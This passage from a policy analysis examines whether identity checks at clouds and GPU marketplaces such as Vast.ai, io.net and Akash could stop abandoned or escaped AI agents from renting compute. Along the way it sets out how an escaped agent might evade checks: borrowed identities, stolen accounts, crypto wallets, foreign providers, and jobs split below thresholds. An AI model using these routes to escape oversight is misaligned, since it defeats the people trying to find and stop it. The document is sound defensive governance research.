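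Confidential computing might eventually give providers better evidence by letting customers prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest. This would use trusted execution environments, like those that Spore.fun's agents ran in. For example, Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could prove which tests it had run on a model. A customer might also be able to prove which agent program was running, but that would not show that a person was supervising it.

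### Who gives the orders a month later

An AWS account comes with a powerful login called the root user, which AWS advises against using for routine tasks. The account holder can grant narrower access for those. Software can use a key, a secret string that it attaches to each request, or take on a role, which is a set of permissions. When an agent requests a new server, the cloud's software checks that the credentials are valid and that the permissions cover the request, but not who decided to make it.

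Suppose an engineer opens an AWS account on March 1 with a passport and a company card, then gives an agent a role that lets it start servers. On March 20 the engineer leaves the company. On April 1 the agent starts four more servers, following its instructions to expand when work piles up. AWS correctly records a verified customer, a valid request and a working card, but nobody at the company knows that the agent is running.

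A verified account therefore shows that somebody passed a check when it was opened. The provider would need current evidence to know whether a person is in charge now.

Good administrative practice can widen the gap. AWS advises companies to register accounts under a shared mailing list instead of one employee's address, so that they keep access to their servers when people leave. But this also means an account can easily stay open after the person who opened it has left, and warnings may go to a list where everyone assumes someone else is reading them.

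Newer tools make it easier to trace an agent back to a person. In *Building the agentic cloud*, Lu and Wang (2026) list several from Cloudflare, an American company that hosts and protects websites, including permissions for particular resources, automatic cancellation of leaked keys, and a way for agents to sign in on behalf of a named user rather than through a shared service account. That sign-in could let an investigator learn which employee had set up the agent. But the agent would keep running after that employee left unless the company cancelled its access.

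### Clouds that let agents sign up

On April 30, 2026, Cloudflare began letting agents open accounts. As Cloudflare (2026) describes it, the user first signs in to the payment company Stripe and asks an agent to build something. The agent chooses the services it needs from a catalogue. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare creates an account if the user doesn't have one. The agent then receives a key that lets it put a program online, and Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token so that the agent never sees the card number.

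Cloudflare advertised this with the line "agents can now be Cloudflare customers", but the account belongs to the user who signed in to Stripe, and a human has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service. The delegated agent fills in the forms. Cloudflare's announcement does not explain how the company would know that the human, not the agent, had accepted the terms.

Any platform with signed-in users can also take Stripe's role in this arrangement, including a company that sells a coding agent. Cloudflare would then rely on that platform's identity check, much as AWS relies on the bank that issued a customer's credit card. The strength of the check would depend on the platform. Stripe handles payments and has strong reasons to know whom it is dealing with, but a young software company may know its users only by their email addresses.

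General Compute, a Californian company that sells model output, went further and announced that agents would be able to sign up by themselves, create keys and start using models "without human intervention", according to Claw Times. The company planned to open the service to everyone on May 15, 2026. The report does not mention whose name or card would be on such an account. The service resembles Cloudflare's if a person has to add a card first, or Conway Cloud, where the automatons buy their servers, if an agent can pay from a crypto wallet without giving a name.

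| Service | What an agent can do by itself | Whose identity stands behind the account |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Azure, Google Cloud | Use an existing account within its permissions | Whoever signed up with a card and phone |
| Cloudflare through Stripe | Open an account, buy services, put programs online | The user signed in to Stripe |
| Cloudflare through another platform | The same | That platform's user, as well as the platform has checked |
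| General Compute | Sign up, create keys, use models | Unclear |
| Conway Cloud | Sign in with a wallet, rent virtual machines | Nobody's |

Cloudflare's arrangement might let an abandoned agent that still has access to its owner's Stripe login open accounts with companies the owner has never heard of, all under the owner's real name. An investigator could easily trace these accounts to the owner. But anyone trying to shut the agent down would have to find all of them, and Stripe would be the best place to start.

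### False and borrowed identities

To pass an identity check, an escaped agent would need a false or borrowed identity. Human fraudsters already use forged or stolen documents, strangers paid to open accounts, and companies that exist only on paper. The agent could also avoid the check by buying from a reseller that doesn't ask for identification, or by taking over an honest customer's account.

Some providers have tightened their checks because of such fraud. is*hosting's *Why Do I Need to Complete KYC?* says the hosting company used to moderate accounts itself without asking for documents. It says the company added KYC because, since the arrival of AI, suspicious people had been turning up with stolen or generated documents and cards, and it implies there were hundreds of them. This is one company explaining an unpopular step to its customers, and it doesn't say what share of sign-ups were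 fraudulent. Microsoft mentions fraud as a reason for quotas, which shows that large clouds plan for it, but not how often it happens.

As is*hosting shows, a small provider can afford to check every customer's documents. An outside company, Sumsub, runs the checks, usually in about five minutes but sometimes in a couple of hours. If the check catches forgeries, it could keep out an escaped agent.

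It would be less useful for tracing an agent afterwards. The hosting company does not store the documents, and Sumsub deletes them after verification unless the customer chooses to save them. Banks, by contrast, have to keep identifying data for years. Deleting the documents protects honest customers if somebody breaks into the database, but it may remove evidence an investigator would want.

Hired stand-ins would pass a document check, so the best way to deter them is to hold account holders responsible for what runs on their accounts. People might be less willing to lend their names if they had to pay the bills and answer questions from the police. This would be less of a deterrent to someone who has no money or lives where the police won't ask, and it would be unfair to victims of identity theft.

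To deal with shell companies, Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. They are writing about the few customers who rent enough compute to train the most advanced models. No provider could afford such a report on a customer who pays $350 a month for an RTX 4090.

Resellers would have to check their own customers, as under the 2024 proposed rule. A stolen account is harder to catch with identity checks, because the name on it is real and verified. The provider has to notice a change in behaviour, such as an account that has run one small website for years and suddenly requests GPUs in six regions.

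### Checks that continue after sign-up

Repeated verification is the most direct way to find an account that nobody is minding. Suppose the provider asks the account holder to confirm every T days that a person is still in charge and suspends the account if there is no answer within g days. If owners are equally likely to walk away at any point in the cycle, an abandoned agent keeps running for an average of

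$$\frac{T}{2} + g$$

days. With a monthly check and a week to answer, that is 22 days. With a yearly check and the same week, it is about 190.

Such a check fails if the agent can answer it. Many agents read and send their owners' email, so an agent could click a confirmation link as a routine part of its job, with no intention to deceive. The confirmation should require something the agent doesn't have. AWS already recommends a second login factor for the root user, such as a code from a phone. A provider could accept the confirmation only from that login, which an agent with limited permissions can't use.

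Suspending an account can harm a customer who is in charge of it. The suspended AWS customer was a real person who missed one email and lost access to the account. If the account had been running a hospital's booking system, the suspension would have done far more harm than most forgotten agents do. A provider could reduce the damage by first blocking new servers and leaving the existing ones running. That would stop an agent from spreading while giving a customer who missed the email time to reply.

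**Spending limits.** By default, Stripe limits an agent's spending to $100 a month at any one provider, and the user can arrange a higher limit. The default would cover a small server and some cheap model output, but not an RTX 4090. It protects the owner from an unexpectedly large bill, but it doesn't stop an abandoned agent, because the allowance renews every month. A fixed sum that a person had to top up would stop the agent once the money ran out.

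Alerts can catch sudden changes, including those that occur after an account is stolen. In *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, Jones, Samborski and Liao list Cloudflare's August 2026 products, including analytics that attribute AI activity to real users and make jumps in spending easier to notice. They also describe Cloudflare's change from assessing a bot's risk once to "continuous trust". Continuous assessment suits unattended agents better than a check at sign-up does. But if an account's owner has left, an alert achieves nothing unless the provider acts when nobody replies.

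Some useful limits don't depend on identity. By default, AWS blocks its servers from sending mail to the public internet through port 25, the standard channel between mail servers, and customers have to ask the company to lift the restriction. This makes it harder for an agent to send scam emails from its own mail server.

### Can "Know Your Agent" bind an agent that has no principal?

"Know Your Agent" schemes would apply KYC checks to the software as well as the customer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* lists them as a way to keep someone accountable when an agent buys services, along with clear rules on liability and on when the agent must consult a human. The paper assumes that every agent has a principal, the person or institution it acts for. The principal gives the agent a mandate, and the other party to a deal can check that the agent has stayed within it.

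Such a scheme could be an improvement when a delegated agent rents compute. The provider would know that the customer was using an agent, which legal person had authorised it, how much it could spend and whether it could start copies of itself. The paper also points out that one agent may depend on another agent, a model company and a wallet operator, so a record of each step would help show who was responsible when something went wrong.

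An abandoned agent would still have a named principal. The scheme would help if the mandate expired and only the principal could renew it. A mandate with no end date would have the same weakness as an ordinary cloud account, because it would still name a person who no longer supervised the agent.

An escaped agent could not get a mandate honestly, since nobody had authorised it to leave, so the scheme can't link it to anyone. At best, the scheme lets providers turn the agent away for having no mandate, but only if they can tell that it is an agent. An escaped agent would have good reason to pose as a human customer, who needs no mandate. To prevent this, providers would have to verify that their human customers were human, which depends on ordinary KYC and the quality of its document checks.

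*Agent-to-Agent Finance* contrasts regulated finance with decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain replace banks and brokers. In regulated finance, software can't become a customer on its own, because someone has to open an account, pass KYC and settle who is liable. A wallet controlled by software can trade in decentralised finance without any of these steps. A Know Your Agent scheme would therefore add information in regulated finance, but an agent without a principal could ignore it in decentralised finance.

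Hadfield and Koh's second option is to make agents legal persons. An agent could then pass a Know Your Agent check in its own name, and the people it harmed could claim against its assets. The provider would have a properly identified customer, but the agent would still have no human supervising it.

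## How does one rent a GPU from Vast.ai, io.net or Akash, and who there could check identity?

Every rental on Vast.ai or io.net goes through a single company that could check the renter's identity, but people can rent on Akash without going through such a company.

### Vast.ai: an email address and $5

To rent from Vast.ai, a customer creates an account, clicks a link in a verification email and buys at least $5 of credit. At November's median price, $5 pays for about ten hours on an RTX 4090. According to Vast.ai's *Billing*, it accepts cards through Stripe, and cryptocurrency through the payment companies BitPay and Crypto.com. The documented steps don't require an identity document. A card is usually linked to a verified person, but a crypto payment may not be, unless the payment company runs its own check. If the customer leaves the invoice details blank, the invoice shows only an email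 address.

The customer then searches the listings by chip, memory and price, and picks a template (a ready-made software setup). The templates include Kimi K3, for eight B300 GPUs, and Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on one consumer card when compressed, so an agent would not have to install a model from scratch.

Vast.ai advertises *Agent-Ready AI Infrastructure*, on which agents "procure" their own compute, under the slogan "No humans required." But in its guide *Using Vast.ai with Agents*, a person opens the account, creates an API key and gives it to a coding agent. The agent can then check the balance, find the cheapest suitable machine, rent it and shut it down. This is a delegated agent using its owner's account. An escaped agent with a mailbox and some cryptocurrency might be able to open its own account, since the documented steps are ones that models handled well in AISI's tests.

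The machines' owners, called hosts, range from high-security data centers to hobbyists with a few machines at home, according to Vast.ai's *FAQ*. A new host opens a separate account, accepts a hosting agreement and installs Vast.ai's software. Vast.ai marks some machines as "verified", but this describes their reliability and performance, not the owner's identity.

Hosts who want Vast.ai's more valuable data-center label must pass an identity check. *Become a Certified Data Center* requires that a registered business own the equipment, offer at least five GPU servers, and have its owners' identities verified. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* adds that Vast.ai compiles documents on these companies' ownership structure and source of funds. Fewer than 10 per cent of hosts have the label, according to *For Neoclouds*, though their share of the GPUs is probably larger because of the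 five-server minimum.

Vast.ai already runs KYC checks, but on sellers. This makes commercial sense because a hospital that sends patient data to someone else's computer wants to know who that person is, while the seller mostly cares about being paid.

Renters and hosts on Vast.ai learn little about each other. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of GPU clouds, criticizes Vast.ai for showing renters which country a machine is in but not who owns it. Hosts have no established way to message a renter. If a host noticed odd traffic from a machine at home, only Vast.ai could connect that traffic to an account.

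A host also can't easily end a rental. When a customer accepts an offer, Vast.ai fixes the price and end date in a contract that the host cannot change, even by removing the machine from the listings. The host could still unplug the machine, but that would break the agreement and lower the machine's reliability score. When the contract expires, the machine stops unless the host extends it, so an agent that means to keep running has to save its work and move to another machine from time to time.

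Money is the other limit, because Vast.ai stops a customer's machines when the balance reaches zero. If there is no card on file, it deletes the stored data after a grace period that depends on past spending. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency would lose its memory if it ran out of money and had no copy elsewhere. But if the owner saved a card and turned on automatic billing, Vast.ai keeps charging the card, so an abandoned agent can continue running until the card expires or someone notices the charges.

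Regulators could easily find the company. A post in the fast.ai forum thread *Vast.ai* identifies it as Vast.ai Inc., a Delaware corporation also registered in California. But an agent could still avoid an identity check if the law required one only for people who buy credit. One customer can transfer credit to another using only an email address, so a verified person could fund an unverified account. The law would have to require a check on every account that rents a machine.

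### io.net: an agent that pays its own bill

io.net also draws on outside owners, whom it calls suppliers. They have to lock up some of the company's own crypto token as a deposit. For one of Apple's M4 computers, the deposit is 200 tokens, according to io.net's *Overview*. A deposit may discourage cheating, but it doesn't reveal who the supplier is. The renter deals with io.net, inc., which holds the account, sells the credits and passes orders on to the network.

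On March 25, 2026, io.net launched a service for agents. In its press release, published by The Green Sheet as *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), the company promised that agents could rent GPUs "without human intervention". On its blog page *Ai Infrastructure Compute*, it listed logins and KYC verification among the "human barriers" it meant to remove. *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026), an article by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, claimed that the service "removes the human entirely".

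io.net's own guide, *Agent Cloud*, shows what happens in practice. The service uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools. The agent first requests a list of hardware, with the location of some of the machines. It chooses a configuration, requests a price estimate, and sends an order to deploy either a virtual machine or a container, which is a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. Later it can check on the machine, add hours or shut it down.

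If the account has enough credit, the machine starts. If not, io.net replies with a bill under x402, a payment protocol named after the standard web server reply "402 Payment Required". The bill lists the amount, the currency, the blockchain and the address to pay. io.net currently accepts USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on the Solana blockchain. Amounts are in millionths, so 3,820,000 means 3.82 USDC. The agent transfers the exact amount in one payment and then repeats its order.

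The bill covers the shortfall plus the payment company's fee, with a minimum of $1. Suppose an account has $2.00 of credit and the agent wants five hours on a machine that costs 48 cents an hour. The total is $2.40, which leaves a shortfall of 40 cents, so the agent pays $1 and up to 60 cents stays in the account. The agent can repeat this while its wallet has money, and nobody has to open the io.net website.

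All of this depends on an API key, which comes from an io.net account. The setup instructions tell the user to copy a personal key from the company's website, and requests without a valid key fail. x402 automates only the payment. The launch claims are fair for an agent whose owner has signed up once and given it a key, but wrong if they mean that software with only a wallet can rent a GPU from io.net, as it can from Conway Cloud.

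It is less certain how much the account reveals about the renter. io.net's 2024 *Privacy Policy* listed names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers and job titles among the data it might collect, but did not commit the company to verifying names.

Paying by x402 could also weaken two signals that normally expose an unsupervised agent. The first is an unpaid bill. If an owner forgets an agent and the owner's card expires, the account runs out of credit, but an agent with its own wallet can keep paying. The second is an unexpectedly large bill, which is often how the victim of a stolen cloud key finds out. If an escaped agent steals a key and adds its own money to the account, the victim might see strange machines there but no missing money.

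io.net could presumably cancel the key or close the account in either case, and its press release mentions that developers can set spending limits. A limit on credit bought by card would do little against an agent that tops up from a wallet, so the limit would have to cover total spending.

x402 itself is becoming respectable. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) reports that those three companies set up a foundation to govern it, which Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services joined. The amounts are still small. BlockEden.xyz repeats figures from the crypto exchange Coinbase of 165 million payments by late April 2026, worth about $50 million altogether. That is an average of 30 cents, less than a third of io.net's minimum, so most of the payments probably had nothing to do with renting GPUs.

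The large clouds' membership could matter more than the current volume. A cloud that let new customers pay in stablecoins instead of by card could no longer rely on the bank's identity check, and would have to run its own to replace it.

### Akash: orders, bids and leases

On Akash, each rental is a small auction:

1. The renter writes a file that describes the software to run, the processor, memory and GPU it needs, and the highest acceptable price.
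2. The renter's wallet signs a transaction that publishes the order on the blockchain and puts a deposit in escrow, an account controlled by the network's software.
3. Providers, who run the machines, see the order. Their software usually bids automatically.
4. The renter accepts a bid, which creates a lease, and sends the provider the instructions for starting the software.
5. The provider draws its rent from the escrow account as time passes. The lease ends when the deposit runs out or when either side closes it.

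The network identifies the renter by a wallet address. An agent can create a wallet in a second, so this doesn't stop it from renting. The blockchain publicly records which wallet leased from which provider, when, and at what price. Investigators who found a harmful agent on one machine could use this record to look for other leases from the same wallet, although a careful agent could use a new wallet each time.

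An Akash provider has more power over a rental than a Vast.ai host does, because it can decline to bid on an order and can close a lease. But it has little information to base those decisions on. It can see from the renter's order and instructions how large a machine the renter wants and which software to start, but not whether a person is in charge.

Many Akash customers never use the blockchain directly. Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, offers a website called Akash Console. On its blog, Akash Network advertises a way for credit-card customers to manage their rentals through software, "no blockchain knowledge needed". Console can also refill a card customer's escrow automatically, which prevents interruptions but, like Vast.ai's automatic billing, helps an abandoned agent keep running. Someone has to convert the card payment into a blockchain deposit, presumably Overclock Labs,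 so a Console customer who pays by card is in much the same position as a customer of io.net.

Overclock Labs also manages part of the supply through Homenode, a program that lets people rent out an RTX 4090 or 5090 at home by joining a regional cluster. Akash Network's *Terms of Service* (2026) for the program require a name, an email address, a password and a wallet address. Owners must also declare that they are not from a country under US sanctions, such as Iran or North Korea. Overclock Labs can close owners' accounts and remove machines whose hardware it reasonably suspects was misrepresented. These terms apply to people who supply GPUs, and they rely on declarations rather than documents.

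In *Provider Content Moderation* (Akash Enhancement Proposal 38, or AEP-38), Murty (2024) proposes tools to help Akash providers block applications that violate their own policies. A community database would list known offensive applications by region, and each provider could adapt the list. The stated motive is to protect providers' reputations.

AEP-38 is still a draft, which Murty created in December 2024 and last updated in July 2025. Its estimated completion date is December 31, 2026. The tools would recognise applications, not renters. A provider could add a known self-copying agent such as the Automaton to its list, but someone could evade a simple match by renaming or repackaging the program. An agent running in an ordinary container would look like thousands of other customers' software.

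| | Vast.ai | io.net | Akash through the Console | Akash directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines | Outside hosts | Outside suppliers | Independent providers | Independent providers |
| Who takes the renter's money | Vast.ai | io.net | Presumably Overclock Labs | The network's escrow account, which pays the provider |
| What the renter discloses | Email address, payment details | Account details, possibly unverified | Card details | A wallet address |
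| Who can end a rental early | The renter; presumably Vast.ai | The renter; presumably io.net | The renter, the provider; presumably Overclock Labs | The renter, the provider |
| Whom a law could most easily bind | Vast.ai | io.net | Overclock Labs | Each provider |

### Whom the 2024 proposed rule would reach

If the Commerce Department revived its 2024 proposed rule, every US person that "offers" infrastructure as a service would have to identify its customers. The department wrote the rule with companies like Amazon in mind, which own the machines, hold the accounts and take the money. At a marketplace, different people may do each of these things, and the rule does not specify which of them counts as offering the service.

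Vast.ai would almost certainly be covered. It is an American corporation, and its customers open accounts with it and can run software of their choice. Vast.ai would struggle to argue that it only introduces renters to hosts, because it sells the credit, sets the contract terms and stops the machines when the money runs out.

It is less clear whether the rule covers machines abroad, because it applies only to products that a US person owns or that operate on US territory. If the product is Vast.ai's rental service, Vast.ai owns it wherever the machine is, and would have to identify a foreign customer who rents a gaming computer in Warsaw. If the product is the computer, a Polish owner's machine falls outside the rule, and an agent could avoid the check by renting from a host abroad. The text in AGORA defines the product as a "product or service", which favours the broader reading, but Commerce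 could easily settle the question.

io.net, inc. is in much the same position. It launched its agent service from New York, so it should count as a US person wherever it was founded.

**Hosts and suppliers.** An American hobbyist with one RTX 4090 on Vast.ai is a US person who, in ordinary language, offers computing to others. Since the rule sets no minimum size, it might require this person to write a customer identification program for renters they can't message. But the hobbyist may have no customers to identify, because the rule defines an account as a formal business relationship for providing the service, and the renter has that relationship with Vast.ai. Vast.ai's documentation, however, describes each rental as a contract that arises from the host's offer, so a cautious lawyer would want Commerce to settle the point.

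Akash's shared software is neither an individual nor an organisation, so the rule can't impose duties on it. Commerce might try to apply the rule to the holders of Akash's token collectively, since they vote on changes to the network and the definition of an entity includes an "association" and a "group". A federal court in California set some precedent for this in 2023, when it treated the Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who governed a trading protocol, as an organisation that a US regulator could sue. However, nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and the case concerned a different law. Even if Commerce won, the token holders would have no office that could inspect passports. A court could at most order them to change the software, and many of them would live abroad.

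The rule would treat Overclock Labs' two roles differently. Its work on the protocol probably falls outside the definition, because writing and publishing software is not the same as offering someone a server. Running the Console, a website that takes a customer's card and obtains a server in return, looks very much like offering one. The company seems to be American, since its terms refer to California law and US sanctions. If so, it would have to identify the Console's foreign customers. If Commerce saw the Console as a reseller of other people's servers, the company would still need a program, but it could adopt an American provider's program by agreement.

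**Providers on Akash.** A Texas company that rents out ten A100s through Akash, for example, would fit the definition better than anyone else on the network, because it is a US person, owns the machines, accepts each lease and receives the rent. It would need a foreign customer's name and contact details before opening an account, but its bidding software receives only a wallet address.

The company would have a weak defence if it argued that leasing to an unknown wallet isn't a "formal business relationship", because the definition also requires a record of the transactions, which the blockchain provides. It could comply by bidding only on orders from wallets whose owners had registered with it beforehand, but then it would no longer be taking part in a permissionless market.

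The rule wouldn't apply to a provider in Singapore that owns its machines and runs them there. An order on Akash reaches foreign providers as easily as American ones, so a renter could avoid registering by choosing a foreign provider's bid.

The rule as drafted would thus cover the three companies and the American providers on Akash, but not the protocol or the foreign providers. Commerce could clarify the rule by assigning the duty to whichever company holds the renter's account or balance, and to the machine's owner only if no company does. That would relieve the hobbyist on Vast.ai of the duty without exempting the Texas company. Foreign providers would remain uncovered unless their own governments passed similar rules.

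### Where a check could attach

Identity checks would be easiest to add at the companies that renters sign up with. Vast.ai already verifies some of its hosts, and it could ask renters for the same documents. At MicroDC, a small marketplace, the *Terms of Service* (2026) require every renter and host to confirm an email address and phone number, upload a government ID and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. MicroDC's terms show that a marketplace can write such a policy, but they don't show whether it can attract many customers with it.

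An identity check at this point could stop an escaped agent from renting, if the agent couldn't defeat it. It would also give investigators a name. On Akash, the check would cover only orders placed through the Console website, because an agent that can sign a blockchain transaction can order without it.

The machine's owner is the only party that every renter must deal with. On Akash, owners could require a credential, a digital certificate showing that a company they trust had checked the renter. Akash already lets auditors sign statements about providers, and renters can require such a signature. Adapting this feature so that owners could require signed statements about renters would be a modest technical change. But owners would have to choose to use it, and those who did would lose business to those who didn't.

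Asking owners to inspect renters' identity documents themselves would be worse. A hobbyist can't tell a forged passport from a real one. An RTX 4090 would earn them at most about $350 a month, which leaves little to pay a specialist. Honest renters would also have to send copies of their passports to strangers. A credential avoids this because it shows the owner that somebody has passed a check without revealing the documents.

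**Where money becomes crypto.** Most large exchanges identify customers who buy stablecoins with ordinary money. If a person funds an agent's wallet this way, investigators can try to follow the coins back to the exchange and ask for the person's name. This helps trace an agent that someone released on purpose. But an agent that earns stablecoins and pays its rent with them never needs an exchange. x402 makes this easier because an agent can also use it to charge for its own services.

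Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze the coins at a particular address. If investigators knew an agent's wallet, they could ask Circle to freeze its coins. The agent would then stop when its prepaid time ran out, even if nobody knew who started it. This would not work against Bitcoin, which has no issuer, and an agent could spread its money over many wallets.

An agent could also rent through a company's app rather than directly from the marketplace. io.net lets an app with many users attach a different key to each request. If such an app used a single account for all its users, io.net would know only the app's owner. A rule about marketplaces would need to treat the app as a reseller, as the 2024 proposed rule treats foreign companies that sublet servers.

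### The case for letting anyone rent

Advocates of open access point to how concentrated the cloud industry is. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about 63 per cent of global cloud capacity, according to an essay in Fortune (2026). The essay argues that a newcomer such as TikTok could still break into social media, but that in AI, access to compute is "a prerequisite for existence, not just for scale", so whoever controls the machines decides who can take part.

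Gaurav Sharma, io.net's chief executive, makes a related argument about the companies and research projects that never start because their founders can't get GPUs. He wants a market with "enough doors that nobody has to wait for permission to build." He has an obvious interest in this, since io.net sells access to GPUs.

The advocates' most concrete argument is price. io.net advertises savings of up to 70 per cent over traditional clouds, and Vast.ai claims to cut the cost of GPU computing to between a third and a fifth. These are the sellers' own figures, but independent price lists also show large gaps between the hyperscalers and the cheapest offers. PAICON, one of Vast.ai's featured customers, uses rented GPUs to develop cancer diagnostics, so hobbyists aren't the only ones who save.

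In its press release, io.net criticizes AWS and Google Cloud for lengthy onboarding and minimum commitments. An AWS account usually opens within minutes, but the large clouds' GPU quotas are a real obstacle. Google automatically refused a single small GPU to the customer with the Korean speech model, which is the kind of arbitrary exclusion that advocates have in mind.

None of this is a strong argument against identity checks in particular. Marketplaces are cheap mainly because they use consumer cards and idle machines, and a five-minute document check would not change that. A customer who passed it could rent at once, without explaining the project to anyone. The stronger objection is that some honest people couldn't or wouldn't complete the check, because they have no passport, live in a country whose documents the checking company doesn't accept, or have good reason to fear a record of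 what they rent. Being able to rent with a wallet, without giving a name, is valuable to them, and a check at every gateway would take that away.

The networks that offer this access are small next to the hyperscalers. Vast.ai lists more than 20,000 GPUs. io.net's press release lists more than 10,000, while a BlockEden.xyz article from a few weeks later gives roughly 30,000, perhaps because the later figure includes machines that are registered but not available. The same article lists more than 435,000 "GPU containers" for Aethir, a rival network, but these may not correspond to whole chips.

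Vast.ai is much smaller than AWS, for which Amazon reported about $108 billion in sales in 2024. If all of Vast.ai's 20,000 GPUs were H100s rented around the clock at the November median price, they would bring in about $690 million a year. The true figure must be far lower, because many are consumer cards and some stand idle.

A small market share would not limit unattended agents much, because they need few GPUs. A thousand agents with one GPU each would occupy 5 per cent of the machines on Vast.ai.

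## How low would the threshold have to be, and what would that cost everyone else?

None of those thousand agents would have to identify itself under the KYC scheme that Egan and Heim proposed for compute providers in October 2023. The scheme exempts small customers because it was meant to show the US government who was training the most powerful AI models.

### A scheme for watching the largest customers

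When Egan and Heim wrote, US export controls kept Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips but not from renting them. The government also had no regular way to find out who was training frontier models, which are highly capable and might have dangerous abilities. Compute providers could help with both problems. They can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip.

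The checks would apply only to customers whose total use approached a threshold, measured by how many calculations, or operations, their rented chips could perform. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total without looking at customers' code. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and a customer who reached it without passing the check would lose access.

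The check would be thorough. A company would have to supply proof of incorporation, lists of its directors and board members, and the home addresses and government ID numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners. The provider would compare these with government registries and record whom it approved or refused. It would report customers who were on US blacklists, had strong ties to a country of concern, or wanted far more compute than leading models needed. Unclear funding could be another warning sign. An escaped agent with a crypto wallet might fit that description, but the provider would investigate only if the agent were about to spend tens of millions of dollars.

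Egan and Heim considered a threshold low enough to cover all AI models but rejected it because it would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. They also left out inference (running finished models), which is what most unattended agents would use compute for. They suggested combining their scheme with President Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers, so that everyone would face a light check and only the largest customers a thorough one. An agent renting a single server would face only the light check, and they didn't work out what that would involve.

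Later proposals kept the high threshold. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) supported the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from President Biden's order on AI, which was high enough to exclude every model that existed at the time. They also wanted providers to report every six months how much compute they rented to each region. These totals could reveal a surge in demand from one country, but they could not reveal an individual agent renting a computer.

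*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more drastic use of KYC, as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for preventing dangerously large training runs. KYC would help authorities trace who was gathering chips, and would work alongside chip registries, export controls and limits that manufacturers would build into the hardware. The paper mentions thresholds of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a computing cluster, which would take about 100,000 H100s.

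### From 10²⁶ operations to one graphics card

The time a rented machine takes to reach a threshold is

$$t = \frac{C}{r}$$

where C is the threshold in operations and r is the machine's top speed in operations per second. On 16-bit numbers, an RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion operations a second, and eight H100s together perform about 7,900 trillion.

| Threshold in operations | One RTX 4090 reaches it in | Eight H100s reach it in |
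|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 9,600 years | 400 years |
| 10²⁵ | 960 years | 40 years |
| 10²⁴ | 96 years | 4 years |
| 10²¹ | 35 days | 35 hours |

To catch an agent on one RTX 4090 within about a month, the threshold would have to be around 10²¹ operations, 100,000 times lower than the one Heim and Egan supported. It would also cover a student who spent five weeks training a small model on the same card, and a start-up on its second day with an eight-H100 server. No threshold can separate an agent from an honest small customer who rents the same machine for the same length of time. Puri's estimates point to the same problem, since harmful campaigns needed less compute than common business tasks.

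Even a threshold of 10²¹ operations would not stop the agent from getting a machine. A provider can count operations only as the customer uses chip-hours, so the agent would have been running for 35 days before the check began. To prevent the first rental, the provider would have to check the customer before the first hour, which means a threshold of zero. An agent that buys model output by the call rents no GPU, so its ordinary server would barely add to the count.

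Regulators will probably have to lower the thresholds for frontier models anyway, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. At a commonly cited rate of improvement, the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023 would then take about 4 × 10²⁴ in late 2026. A threshold lowered at that rate would still be far too high to cover a small agent, since an eight-H100 server would need about 15 years to reach it.

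### Splitting a job to stay below the threshold

Banks in the United States have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some customers responded by splitting their money across several accounts or days. Congress has since made this practice, called structuring, a crime. An AI developer could similarly split a training run across several cloud accounts, each below the threshold.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers three ways to do this. The developer could train the model in stages, passing the partly trained model from one account to the next. It could also use several accounts to train copies of the model in parallel and exchange updates. Or it could disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

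In their method, a provider first flags a job as possible training if its total operations, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a set limit. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest flagging jobs from 10²⁴, so that a developer can't escape notice by cutting the run into a few pieces. The provider or a regulator then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, including jobs that run one after another and parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total is too large or the combined speed too high, somebody inspects the customer.

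A developer can disguise a training run by adding fake activity, but this is of limited help because the training still requires the same computation.

Seferis and Fist's method relies on the assumptions that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers know who their customers are and share reports on large jobs, and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist would count a delay of three years or more as a success, since other models would have overtaken the secret one by then. To make 10²⁶ operations take three years, the limit would have to be roughly the speed of a thousand H100s.

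The paper relies on reasoning rather than experiment, so it gives no rate of missed cases or false alarms. Its argument is convincing for a developer that needs thousands of closely connected chips. The paper identifies one case in which the method would fail, where separate jobs could contribute to the same model while exchanging almost no data. Researchers had already cut the data exchanged by a factor of about 500, though only for models of up to a billion parameters.

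Unattended agents are already close to that situation. Each copy of an agent can work alone, so the copies don't need to exchange much data. An agent on one RTX 4090 would fall below all three limits, and the provider would correctly classify its work as not training. An agent running Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight B300s might reach 10²⁴ operations in three and a half months if the provider counted 4-bit operations, but an inspector would then be looking for a secret training run.

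The other assumptions fail too. Thousands of companies rent out small servers, and an agent doesn't have to finish anything within 18 months. A provider also has to recognise a customer to add up their jobs, and it couldn't do that if an agent opened each account under a different false name.

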